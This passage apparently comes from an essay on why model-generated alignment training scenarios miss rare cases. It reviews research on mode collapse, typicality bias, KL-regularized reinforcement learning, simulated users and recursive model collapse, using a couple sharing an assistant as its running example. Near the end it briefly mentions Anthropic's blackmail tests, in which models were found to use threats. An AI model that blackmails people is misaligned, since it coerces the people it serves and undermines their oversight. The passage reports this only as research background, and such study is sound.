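Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-improvement as "sharpening", in which a model generates several replies, scores them itself, and trains on the ones it rates highest. This adds no information, but it raises the probability of replies the model could already produce. The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π, where π is the probability that the model gives its top-rated reply. If that probability is 1/2 for 99 prompts in 100 and one in a million for the last,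 the coefficient is about 10,000, nearly all of it from the last prompt. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores replies needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to the coefficient. Deliberately exploring unusual replies can avoid this requirement if the family of models has some helpful structure. The analysis assumes that the prompts come from a fixed distribution and that the model is flexible enough to represent the sharpened version.

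A second result is more reassuring about base models. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and a scorer keeps the best. Their "coverage profile" is the probability that a reply drawn from the training data is at least N times more common in the data than in the model's output. If a reply makes up 20% of the data for a given prompt and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the factor is 200, so the reply counts against the model at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000. Best-of-N needs a low coverage profile to succeed, and a low profile is also sufficient. They prove that ordinary training to predict text tends to produce one, but they assume that the text already covers the tasks of interest. They note that nobody can estimate the profile in general, because that would require the true probabilities behind the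 data.

Reinforcement learning has the same limit when the reward is all or nothing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that produced it 3.52% of the time before training ended at 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that had not produced it in 10,000 attempts still never did after training. On a competition maths problem, a model rewarded only for the right answer went from 3.9% to 10.2% correct, but with credit for intermediate steps it reached 92.2%. A version that the researchers had first trained to avoid the answer got better at the steps when given partial credit, but its rate of correct answers stayed at 0%.

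*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses a simplified linear model to explain why feedback after each step helps so much. If a reply takes 20 steps with ten options at each, a model with no useful knowledge may need on the order of 10²⁰ guesses to earn a reward for the whole reply. With feedback after every step, it needs perhaps ten guesses per step, or 200 in all.

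Training by reward can also make a model lose good replies it could give at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, constructed a case in which a basic method drives the probability of the best reply almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This can happen because moving probability from bad replies to mediocre ones raises the average, even if the best reply becomes less likely. The usual penalty for straying from the base model doesn't prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest version of the model helps. Wu and colleagues observed losses in practice when they gave models up to thousands of attempts at each of about 3,400 questions. After reinforcement learning, one small model solved 48 questions that its starting version had never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting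 version had solved.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the result closest to the couple's case. In an idealized limit, reinforcement learning keeps a set S of strategies and discards the rest. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new question, the trained model's success rate there is π₀(S ∩ M)/π₀(S), where π₀ is the base model's probability of using a strategy in the given set. Suppose a base model answers questions about a calendar by reporting everything 75% of the time and by suggesting asking the other person 25% of the time. If every training scenario has a single user, training may keep only the first strategy. The trained model would then never answer the wife well, although the base model would have done so about once in four attempts. Real training rarely reaches this limit, so the second strategy would probably become rare instead of disappearing.

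These results apply to the generator if we treat the instruction to write a scenario as the prompt and the scenario as the reply. A kind of scenario that the generator never produces earns no reward, so reward cannot make it more common. Clay and colleagues could reward intermediate steps because they knew the solution. Partial credit is much harder to give here, because nobody can score how close a scenario comes to one that nobody has thought of.

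Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some, and the model retrains on those. If retraining never makes new outputs possible, the loop can find only what the model could already produce at the start. Even within that range, finding new kinds of output takes more and more samples. If the probability of the j-th most likely kind falls off as 1/j², finding ten times as many kinds takes about a hundred times as many samples. Retraining can also make undiscovered items harder to find. If each round multiplies the ratio of an accepted item's probability to an undiscovered item's by 1.65, that ratio grows about 150-fold in ten rounds. Pulling every round partway back towards a fixed base distribution limits this loss, but cannot add anything that the base distribution lacks. These results assume a deliberately simple model of retraining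 and don't show how fast a real network's outputs would narrow.

### A different prompt gives a different q

A strong objection to much of this is that a generator has no single q. The probabilities depend on the prompt, so a blind spot under one prompt may not be one under another. When Li and colleagues asked models for mathematical theorems, clearer instructions and requests for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10 raised both the number named and the estimated total. So did raising the temperature and switching off nucleus sampling. Even the estimate of what a model "knows" therefore depended partly on the prompt.

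The effect can be very large for scenarios. If a developer asks for conversations in which two people share an assistant, perhaps one in ten will have one of them keeping a secret. A set of 100 such conversations would then have only about a 0.003% chance of lacking that case, compared with 5% for 300,000 scenarios from the earlier prompt. When a developer combines several prompts, the chance that the case is missing from the whole set is the product of the chances for each prompt, so one suitable prompt is enough to fill the gap.

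Someone still has to think of the suitable prompt. If a model also writes the prompts, they too are drawn from a distribution, so the same formula applies. Suppose one in 1,000 of the prompts it writes would lead to shared accounts. A set of 100 prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

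## Why a model's inventions cluster

A model that could give many good answers often keeps giving the same few, which researchers call mode collapse. When asked for a random weekday, the open model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time, according to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*. When Google's Gemma 3 names cities, four of them make up 75% of its answers. A request for a conversation that tests honesty leaves far more choices open, and a generator can make every one of them the same way each time.

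In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's replies to the same request are, using 100 open-ended requests based on ones people had sent to chatbots. They collected 50 replies to each request from every model and report 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is a loose comparison because any two replies to the same request share a subject. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, which is meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

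Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 replies that formed two visible groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

This makes an obvious remedy for blind spots, having another company's model write the tests, less useful. The chance that two generators both miss a kind of scenario is the product of their separate chances only if their habits are independent, and these habits clearly overlap. Jiang and colleagues could not establish why, because the companies keep their training details private, but suggest shared data sources or training on text written by other models as possible causes.

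### What each stage of training removes

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the point in post-training at which a model's replies lose their variety. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. They compared 13 copies on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and contested questions of value. Each copy wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the researchers measured the average distance in meaning between those replies.

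The copies belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line began by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from Think's imitation-trained copy and trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate preference model, and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

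The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks:

| Line of models | Imitation | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reward | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 replies were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones, and those of the finished Think and Instruct models to about 1.8. Varied wording hid this loss in the Think model's stories, whose score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

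Some of the largest losses of variety came on questions of value. PRISM is a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries, partly about their values and controversial subjects. The Think line lost 78% of its variety on it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teachers, which could not represent the range of views such questions call for. The Think model's replies on PRISM still contradicted one another on balance, which could reflect a real spread of opinion or just inconsistency. The Instruct model's replies no longer did, so they had converged in position as well as wording.

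Losing variety does no harm if only wrong answers disappear, so the researchers measured variety again among the correct replies alone on six tasks with checkable answers. Removing wrong answers accounted for over 90% of the narrowing on one coding test, 62% on another, 36% to 43% in maths, and only about 17% on a test of following precise instructions. Inventing a scenario has no single correct result, so story-writing is probably the closest of the 15 tasks. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. A developer who reads scenarios one at a time would therefore see an improvement.

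The RL-Zero models kept their variety but were weaker at maths, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were no better than the base model's.

The number of teachers seems to matter. Instruct's training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think's imitation stage had removed. But Instruct's data also left out written reasoning and included tool use. Both lines ended up about equally narrow, so broader data may only delay the loss of variety.

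### Whether the base model clusters already

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that post-training mostly brings out tendencies the base model already had. The researchers first tested four models, two of them from the Olmo 3 family, on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After imitation training, the replies to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. The requests with the most uniform replies were nearly always the same from one stage to the next.

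They then trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to control what it imitated. They added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y" to 950 general examples. None of the 30 was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model wrote 100 metaphors on each topic and had a clear favourite for every topic except hope. None of the favourites appeared in the added metaphors, so the training supplied the format, and the preference must have come from elsewhere, presumably the base model.

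The next experiment added one metaphor about each topic to the training data and varied how natural the metaphor was. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image later appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt images from food, which it had never used for these topics. After training on a metaphor in which time is a sandwich, it still described time as a river in 48% of cases.

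Finally, the researchers tested base models without any further training. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama used images ranging from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of Llama's metaphors were about a river. With the same prefix, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief 85% and 76% of the time, respectively.

These results show that a base model's inventions can cluster heavily before any alignment training. They give much weaker support to the claim that imitation training cannot introduce a new habit. Fortier and colleagues needed only five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor about time, under 1% of the training examples, to teach it to a model. The experiments also cover only five topics and one kind of writing, and the training runs used one fairly small model. The researchers made only a preliminary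 check of the pretraining text for the source of the favourites, and found that frequency in that text does not predict them.

Clustering may instead come from a small part of a model's post-training data. Current models asked for a story with little direction often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced this habit in Olmo 3 to about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (under 4%), each containing at least one of 11 telltale words. The base model is unlikely to have favoured the name, which is uncommon in literature and on the web. It is unclear why so few stories had a disproportionate influence, but Hamilton and Mimno suggest that alignment training may favour the stories that are safest for work. If so, a preference for inoffensive subjects could also make a generator less likely to write scenarios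 about subjects such as an emptied savings account.

Karouzos et al. and Fortier et al. agree that models already cluster heavily after imitation training, before any preference training. They differ on how much the imitated data matters. The high variety of the RL-Zero models fits either view, because those models were never trained to imitate an assistant, and that training could have either created the clustering or exposed it. Instruct's partial recovery is harder to explain if the data can only expose clustering that already existed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also suggests that the data matters, since it found that imitation training can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of its examples.

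Two experiments would help to settle the question. In one, researchers would train two copies of the same base model on the same prompts, one with replies from two teachers and the other with replies from twenty. If the clustering is latent, the copies should end up about equally narrow. In the other, they would run the untrained base model on all 15 of Karouzos and colleagues' tasks with "Sure! Happy to help." in front. A drop from 3.4 effective replies to about 1.8 would mean that most of the clustering was already in the base model. A developer would then gain little by using a base model as the generator, unless the prompts avoid sounding like a conversation with an assistant.

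### Why training favours the typical answer

Preference training adds a pressure of its own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare replies tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the rating of a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the reply's real quality and π_ref is the base model's probability of writing it, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text over and above its quality.

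A test of this used 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which raters had scored each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but the more typical one tended to score higher for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Part of α could be fair judgement, because a conventional reply may be easier to follow than an equally correct alternative, but a model trained on such ratings would still produce a narrower range of replies.

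Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which one might expect to protect variety. Formally, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why this often fails. If training reaches the best possible solution π*, any two replies with rewards R₁ and R₂ end up in the ratio

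π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R₁ − R₂) / β).

Suppose the starting model, when asked for a scenario about honesty, writes about a verdict on a novel 90% of the time, a job reference 9% of the time and a shared account 1% of the time. If all three earn the same reward, the novel stays 90 times as common as the shared account, whatever the value of β. If a scorer instead rates the novel 0.1 higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is 0.01, the exponential term multiplies that ratio by about 22,000, making the novel roughly two million times as common as the shared account. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β, at which the same small difference in score multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³.

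Typicality bias creates this kind of preference even when the scenarios are equally good. With the bias included, the formula raises each of the starting model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to one. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the shared account falls from one scenario in 100 to about one in 8,000. The formula can also favour a rare scenario. With β at 0.01, the shared account would become as likely as the novel if its reward were just 0.045 higher than the novel's, but someone would have to build that difference into the reward.

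*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the penalty as a restraint that developers have to tune carefully. That is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, in which a weaker penalty usually means more concentration. Both describe where training leads if it runs to the end. The RL-Zero models had no penalty and still kept 93% of their variety, which shows that training need not get that far.

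Neither account explains the loss of variety during imitation, before any reward. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems by Tülu 3, another open model family with published training stages. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after imitation and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before training on preference data. Raters' tastes may still have contributed indirectly, if the models that wrote the examples for imitation had themselves learned from preferences.

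### Asking for several answers at once

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. They reason that if a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, a request for a range of jokes should get the most typical range, which is closer to what the base model learned. Their method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several replies, such as five, with a probability for each. The prompt can also request only unlikely replies, such as those with a probability below 10%.

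In poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as a direct request, and more capable models gained more. In the Tülu test, it preserved about 67% of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for a direct request.

Much of the gain in diversity may come simply from asking for several replies. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were, on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, plain requests for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. For stories, though, only verbalized sampling did better than the direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer, using simple questions that have many answers. With 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87% when also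 asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did about equally well either way.

One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments resembles scenario-writing, because the model had to invent problems for other models to train on. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, another model solved them, and the researchers trained three small models on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on the narrow set of questions produced by requesting them one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Training on questions requested in lists raised it to 34.3%, and verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%, or 37.5% in a version spread over several turns.

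A developer could use the same prompt to get less typical scenarios, but they would still be of the kind requested. For example, if the prompt specifies users with a difficult problem, the less typical scenarios will involve unusual difficult problems.

### Invented users and invented scenarios

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers. The same pressures should apply to scenarios, but far fewer studies measure invented situations directly.

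*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) compares a model's weather reports for ten cities with records of the real weather. The reports covered 21% of the combinations of conditions that occurred. Including a full set of example reports in the prompt raised this only to 24%. In the paper's sample for Phoenix, Arizona, every model-written report describes hot weather without rain, while three of the five real days shown beside them were rainy.

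Simulated users show a similar pattern. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted what each user wanted, and had 24 models play a user with that goal. They then sorted the real and simulated users by behaviour and compared the two distributions on a scale where 0 means no difference. For writing, two groups of real users differed by about 0.02, while real users and those simulated by the closest general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed by 0.47. For coding, the figures were 0.03 and 0.25.

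In the coding conversations, Gemini's simulated users rarely sent the terse, businesslike messages that real people send, and they said thanks, hello and goodbye far too often. Gemini tends to miss messages like "Anything on this Saturday?" Many of the 24 models also behaved much like one another, as models did in *Artificial Hivemind*. In a preliminary test on writing, a small base model came closer to real users than its post-trained version did, which fits the losses that Karouzos and colleagues measured.

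Developers often try to widen the range by giving each simulated user a persona, such as a retired nurse who is learning to program. Triaridis and colleagues tested this on coding conversations by counting the types of real behaviour that at least one simulated user showed:

| Model playing the user | Goal only | Goal and persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 40% | 36% |
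| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26% |

Personas lowered coverage for four of the five models. The models were capable of more, since GPT-4o reached 73% when its instructions listed specific behaviours drawn from real conversations. Personas may work poorly partly because models turn them into stereotypes. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that models greatly overstate how well a person's demographic group predicts their opinions. A hundred personas from one group would then supply few distinct opinions.

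These studies of coding took the users' goals from real conversations, so they cannot show which situations a model would invent. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It brought back 530 of the people who took part in the PRISM conversations and let them raise whatever they liked within broad headings such as personal values, controversial subjects and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment, working from their profile. The simulated participants raised different topics from the real ones and were far more like one another. GPT-4o is now an old model, and GPT-5.5's lead over it in the table suggests that newer models would do better, though still with large gaps.

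When simulated users are too easy to deal with, tests that use them overstate how well the model performs. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI agents succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers volunteered the relevant details at the start, put up with the agents' mistakes and never became truly frustrated.

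Direct measurements of whole scenarios are rarer and suggest less clustering. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.42 among 160 model-written scenarios about handling private information, rising to 0.66 within the same sector, such as health care or finance. The overall average is well below the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues found for replies to a single request, but the scenarios were spread over different sectors, and there is no human-written set to compare them with. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) counts about 300,000 of its generated scenarios as distinct enough that models might respond to them differently. But this count can treat similar situations as distinct. In one pair that the paper prints to illustrate the distances between scenarios, both have a boss deciding how frankly to tell the staff about the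 company's bad finances.

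## How rare cases vanish over successive model generations

The narrowing described so far happens within one model. When developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote, the new model can inherit the old one's gaps and add some of its own, and each later generation can do the same. During this process, which researchers call model collapse, rare cases tend to disappear first, and the general quality of the output may decline later.

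### How chance removes a rare kind

Suppose a set of 1,000 scenarios about honesty includes two (0.2%) in which a couple shares an account. A new model trains on the set and learns exactly how often each kind of scenario occurs. It then writes 1,000 scenarios of its own, which become the only training data for the next model. On average, two of these involve a shared account, but the number varies randomly, and the chance of getting none is 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. If there are none, the next model learns a frequency of zero, and neither it nor any of its successors will write such a scenario.

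The shared account's expected share stays at 0.2% in every generation, because the process isn't biased against it. But it still has about a 71% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. In the other 29% of cases it averages about seven scenarios in 1,000, which keeps the overall average steady. If the process goes on long enough, a single kind takes over the whole set. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, point out that each kind's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so the shared account has a one in 500 chance of taking over.

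Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly rare kinds disappear. If the original data contains λ examples of a rare kind, the chance that it has vanished after k rounds is very close to exp(−λg_k). Here g₁ is 1, and each later value follows from the one before by g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k), so g_k falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. For sets of 1,000 scenarios, the formula gives these chances that a kind has vanished:

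| Examples at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 96% |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% | 93% |
| 5 | 1% | 21% | 42% | 83% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 3% | 46% |

The size of the whole set barely matters, so two examples among a million are about as likely to vanish as two among a thousand. Suresh and colleagues conclude that fairly frequent words and phrases could survive a very large number of rounds, but a blind spot usually involves a kind of situation with few examples or none.

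A measure of overall diversity would give little warning of these losses. A common one is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of each kind of scenario. This is the chance that two scenarios picked at random from the set, with replacement, are of different kinds. In the next generation's set of n scenarios, the two picks are the same scenario with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old shares, so they differ in kind as often as before. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/n. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simple language model.

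With 1,000 scenarios, the diversity score falls by only 0.1% per round. If the original set had 500 kinds with two examples each, the score would fall from 0.998 to about 0.988 over ten rounds, even though about 350 of the 500 kinds would vanish.

Geneticists call the same process genetic drift. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, calculates that a population with two million copies of each gene would take 1.38 million generations to lose half its diversity through drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws a parallel between drift and generative models, and notes that biologists have extended their version to include selection and mutation. In training data, filtering corresponds to selection, and mutation corresponds to anything that introduces a new kind of scenario, such as a person adding one by hand.

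### Imperfect fitting and selective filtering

Larger samples reduce the losses that come from chance. If every generation wrote twice as many scenarios as the one before, the shared account would have about a 4% chance of ever vanishing. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found a similar result for the average error of simple statistical models. The error grows without limit when each generation trains only on a fixed number of samples from the last, but it stays bounded if the sample size grows somewhat faster than linearly with the number of generations. In their simplest example, doubling the sample every generation keeps the squared error within twice that of the first model. However, a developer who began with 1,000 scenarios would need about a million after ten doublings.

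Xu and colleagues also show that the number of samples must grow even faster if the model fits its data with a substantial bias. Shumailov and colleagues say this bias can arise because the network is unable to represent the data exactly or because the training procedure fails to find the best fit. Their example is fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps, which gives a poor fit however much data there is. A language model could make a comparable mistake with the couple, by learning that users keep secrets but losing the detail that the other person uses the same assistant.

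Selective filtering can remove a kind of scenario much faster than chance does. If a scorer accepts scenarios with a shared account half as often as the rest, their share roughly halves every round. After ten rounds it falls from 0.2% to about two in a million, regardless of sample size. The minimum alignment score in Lowet and Kurzeja's advice recipe could have this effect on hard cases.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that a biased filter can cause collapse even if the developer keeps all the earlier data. Their model assumes bell-shaped data. Each generation keeps only the samples closest to some ideal, adds them to the existing pool and trains on all of it. Variety still shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

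Their experiments with image generators partly supported this. They divided real reference images unevenly among ten parties, then ran ten rounds in which a filter kept one in four generated images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, three existing filters left less variety than random choice did. On two other collections, they left at least as much. Filters that combined information from all ten parties preserved the most variety on all three collections.

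Models' skills have also declined despite quality checks on their training data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) trained four families of programming models for five rounds on model-written code, filtered by either an outside check or the model's own review. Every model fell below its starting score on two standard tests. Results were more mixed in *Spend Wisely* (2025), which used a reward model to choose synthetic answers for training in mathematical reasoning. Performance rose and then fell when the number of answers stayed the same each round, but mostly kept improving when the number grew.

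### Whether keeping human data prevents collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate a continuation of each passage. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and the process was repeated. In one version, later models trained only on generated text, while in another, each model's training data also included a random tenth of the original text. The models' ability to predict real text declined in both versions, but only slightly in the second.

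Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with a growing number of odd outputs that the first model would never have produced. For example, after a prompt about medieval church builders, the fifth generation mentioned something translated into more than 100 languages.

The accompanying proof that collapse is inevitable assumes that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Seddik and colleagues analyse the same case and call its end point "total collapse", where the model always writes the same word in a given context. They prove that total collapse is certain when the number of samples per generation is fixed. If all words are equally common at the start and each generation has n samples, total collapse takes at least n generations on average.

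If the original data stays in the mix, diversity remains close to its original level, even if synthetic data far outnumbers a large original set. The frequencies of individual words can still drift. The proof guarantees that they stay close to the first model's only if there is far less synthetic data than original data, but it is conservative, so larger amounts may also be safe. In simulations with ten samples per round, sampling at random from the original data and all past generations led to total collapse in only one of 100 runs over 500 generations. Sampling from a fixed number of recent generations only delayed total collapse.

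Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers throw nothing away. They trained small language models on short children's stories and had each model write a new set for the next one, which started from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories kept rising, and it rose faster at a low temperature. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when each model trained on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

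A simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. After i rounds, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the pool, so the squared error it adds shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never reaches twice that of the first model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a wide family of statistical models.

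*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues can both be right, because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and treats a lasting loss of accuracy as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing.

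This kind of confusion is common. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They describe a graph in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, while another took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a disastrous rise in average error is unlikely for models pretrained on the web, because developers keep their old data and add to it. Taking a simple model at face value, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse begin. They do expect rare cases to disappear, though at an unknown rate. In early 2025 they knew of no work that connected data accumulation to any definition of collapse other than a rise in average error.

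The face images that Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated show that average error can miss the loss of rare features. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in obvious ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The original photographs were in the training set throughout, so the loss must have come from how the model fitted them.

Human-written data also preserves only the kinds of scenario it contains. Suppose each round's 1,000 training scenarios include the same 100 human-written ones, and the previous model writes the other 900. If one of the 100 involves a shared account, that kind of scenario can never disappear from the training data. If none does, the human-written scenarios make its disappearance slightly more likely, because they take up a tenth of the set and so cut the expected share of shared-account scenarios by a tenth every round.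 An expected share that starts at 0.2% falls to 0.07% after ten rounds.

New human-written data can bring back a kind of scenario that has vanished. If people write 100 new scenarios each round, and 0.2% of human-written scenarios involve a shared account, then shared-account scenarios that have vanished have about an 18% chance of returning in any given round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses training on a mixture of newly collected real data and the last model's output, and finds that collapse does not occur if the new real data has enough weight.

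### A steady count can hide a shrinking core

Examples of a given kind can change even when their number stays the same. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags. Bags made up a fifth of the real pictures. Each round's training set had 72 fresh real images and 56 from the previous model. The researchers added random noise to the codes the model used to generate those 56 images.

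After six rounds, a separate classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the model's images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. An image counted as a typical bag if the classifier was at least as confident about it as about the median real bag.

The noise turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier took for bags, which raised the share of bags among the 56 images by about two percentage points in an average round. It also distorted many of the typical bags, which lowered the share of typical bags by almost four points. The experiment covers only one pair of clothing categories and very small training sets, and its largest effect depends on noise that the researchers added on purpose. But even without the noise, typical bags fell to 82% of their original share, although more than half of the training data was real and new every round.

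A developer who only counts the scenarios under each heading could miss the same kind of loss. Suppose a fifth of a set falls under "one user's confidence from another". Over several generations, edits might turn some of these scenarios into group e-mails in which nobody has asked for secrecy, while routine questions about a family calendar are added under the same heading. The heading would still cover a fifth of the set, but few of its scenarios would require a model to keep a secret without lying. To notice the change, the developer would need a separate count of the scenarios that contain this conflict.

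### How far this applies to alignment training

The simplest explanation of collapse fits alignment training poorly, because a kind of case that is missing from one generation's scenarios can return in the next. A new model learns about couples and their secrets mainly from web text, not from its predecessor's scenarios, so it can write about a couple's shared account even if its alignment training never included one. Each round also reuses the constitution, which people mostly wrote, and any tests that people write. There have been only a few generations of assistants so far, not hundreds.

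Each of these sources has limits as a safeguard. A constitution supplies principles but few situations, and it doesn't specify how often each situation should appear. Web text includes many surprise parties but probably few conversations in which an assistant has to keep the party secret, and models write a growing share of that text. A human-written test can reveal failures only in situations its author thought of, and someone must then turn those failures into training data, as Anthropic did after the blackmail tests.

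The habits that successive models share probably also matter more than chance. In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, imitating about 2.3 million answers from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning. By the formula for sampling loss, chance would remove less than a millionth of the diversity of a set that size in one round. The two measures of diversity differ, but the gap is so large that chance can explain almost none of the loss. If each generation has similar preferences and scores its scenarios by similar standards, the same kinds of scenario will be at a disadvantage every time.

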